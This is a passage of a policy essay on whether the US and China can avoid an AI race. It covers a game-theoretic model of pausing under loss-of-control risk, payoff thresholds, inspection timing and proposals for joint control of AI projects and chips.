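Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In his view, making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. A pause would also be a better signal of restraint than spending money, because it would let rivals catch up and reduce what an aggressive leader could later gain. If China refused to join and was determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

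*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show that the usual objection to restraint, that each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, need not hold. In the model, two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe win by its rival is worth 1 − *W*, and loss of control is worth −*C* to both. *W* therefore measures how much better it is to win than to lose.

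A state keeps to a mutual pause if it thinks loss of control would be bad enough. How bad it has to be depends on *W*, on the chance *q* that the rival would win if both paused, and on how uncertain the technology is. With the lowest uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, the condition is approximately

*C* ≥ 5.2*Wq* − 1.

If the states are level and the winner takes everything, *q* is 0.5 and *W* is 1, so *C* has to be at least 1.6, which means each state must think that loss of control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The table compares this with a contest in which the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause.

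| Situation | *C* the leader needs to keep to a mutual pause | *C* the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| The states are level and the winner takes everything | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The leader is well ahead and the winner takes everything | Any | 3.6 |
| The leader is well ahead and the winner's advantage is half as large | Any | 1.3 |

Suppose both states set *C* at 2. If they are level, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, but race if it expects the other to race, because pausing alone would require a *C* of about 8.9. They therefore need trust and some way to check compliance. If one state is well ahead, it will want to pause, but the follower will use the pause to catch up. Halving the winner's advantage would persuade the follower to pause too. A believable promise to share the benefits could therefore help sustain a halt, even if it could not prevent an attack if there were no halt.

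Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence records stated fears and doesn't show what people would give up to reduce the danger. In a game-theoretic study for RAND, Lisa Abraham and colleagues conclude that states may still race even if they think the risks outweigh the advantage of coming first, although cooperation is more stable in that case.

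Roussel and colleagues' model has no option to attack and assumes that the race ends with the first success. In reality, rivals would need to detect a breach in time to respond. Suppose a leader that secretly resumed work would need six months to gain a decisive advantage, and inspectors would notice after two. Its rivals would have four months to restart their own projects or sabotage the leader's. If better algorithms reduced the six months to two, inspectors would notice too late for rivals to respond. A halt would change a rival's calculation more than any public promise could, but only as long as inspections kept up with the technology.

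### Shared control

A rival that shared control of the leading project would need to rely less on the leader's promises. The American and Chinese governments could, for example, run a joint project in which neither could train or use a system without the other's consent. Patell and Guest mention a proposal by Onni Aarne and James Petrie to build controls into chips, which could keep countries roughly level even if one would otherwise pull far ahead. In principle, either arrangement could prevent the shift in power rather than only penalise the leader for misusing its power.

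Dean Acheson's committee faced a similar problem in 1946, because a government might seize the international authority's nuclear plants on its own territory. The committee suggested distributing the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized its plants, the others would still have theirs. Data centres could be distributed in the same way, but a government that seized one might also copy the AI and run it elsewhere without its partners' consent. The chips would have to prevent this, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them.

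Joint control would also require both governments to accept a veto over their most valuable technology, a far greater concession than a waiting period. A leader confident of winning would have little reason to offer it unless it feared an attack or losing control of its AI. Countries outside the arrangement might feel less safe, because the two strongest powers could use superintelligence together against everyone else. Russia, for example, could have more reason to attack even if the pact removed China's reason to do so.
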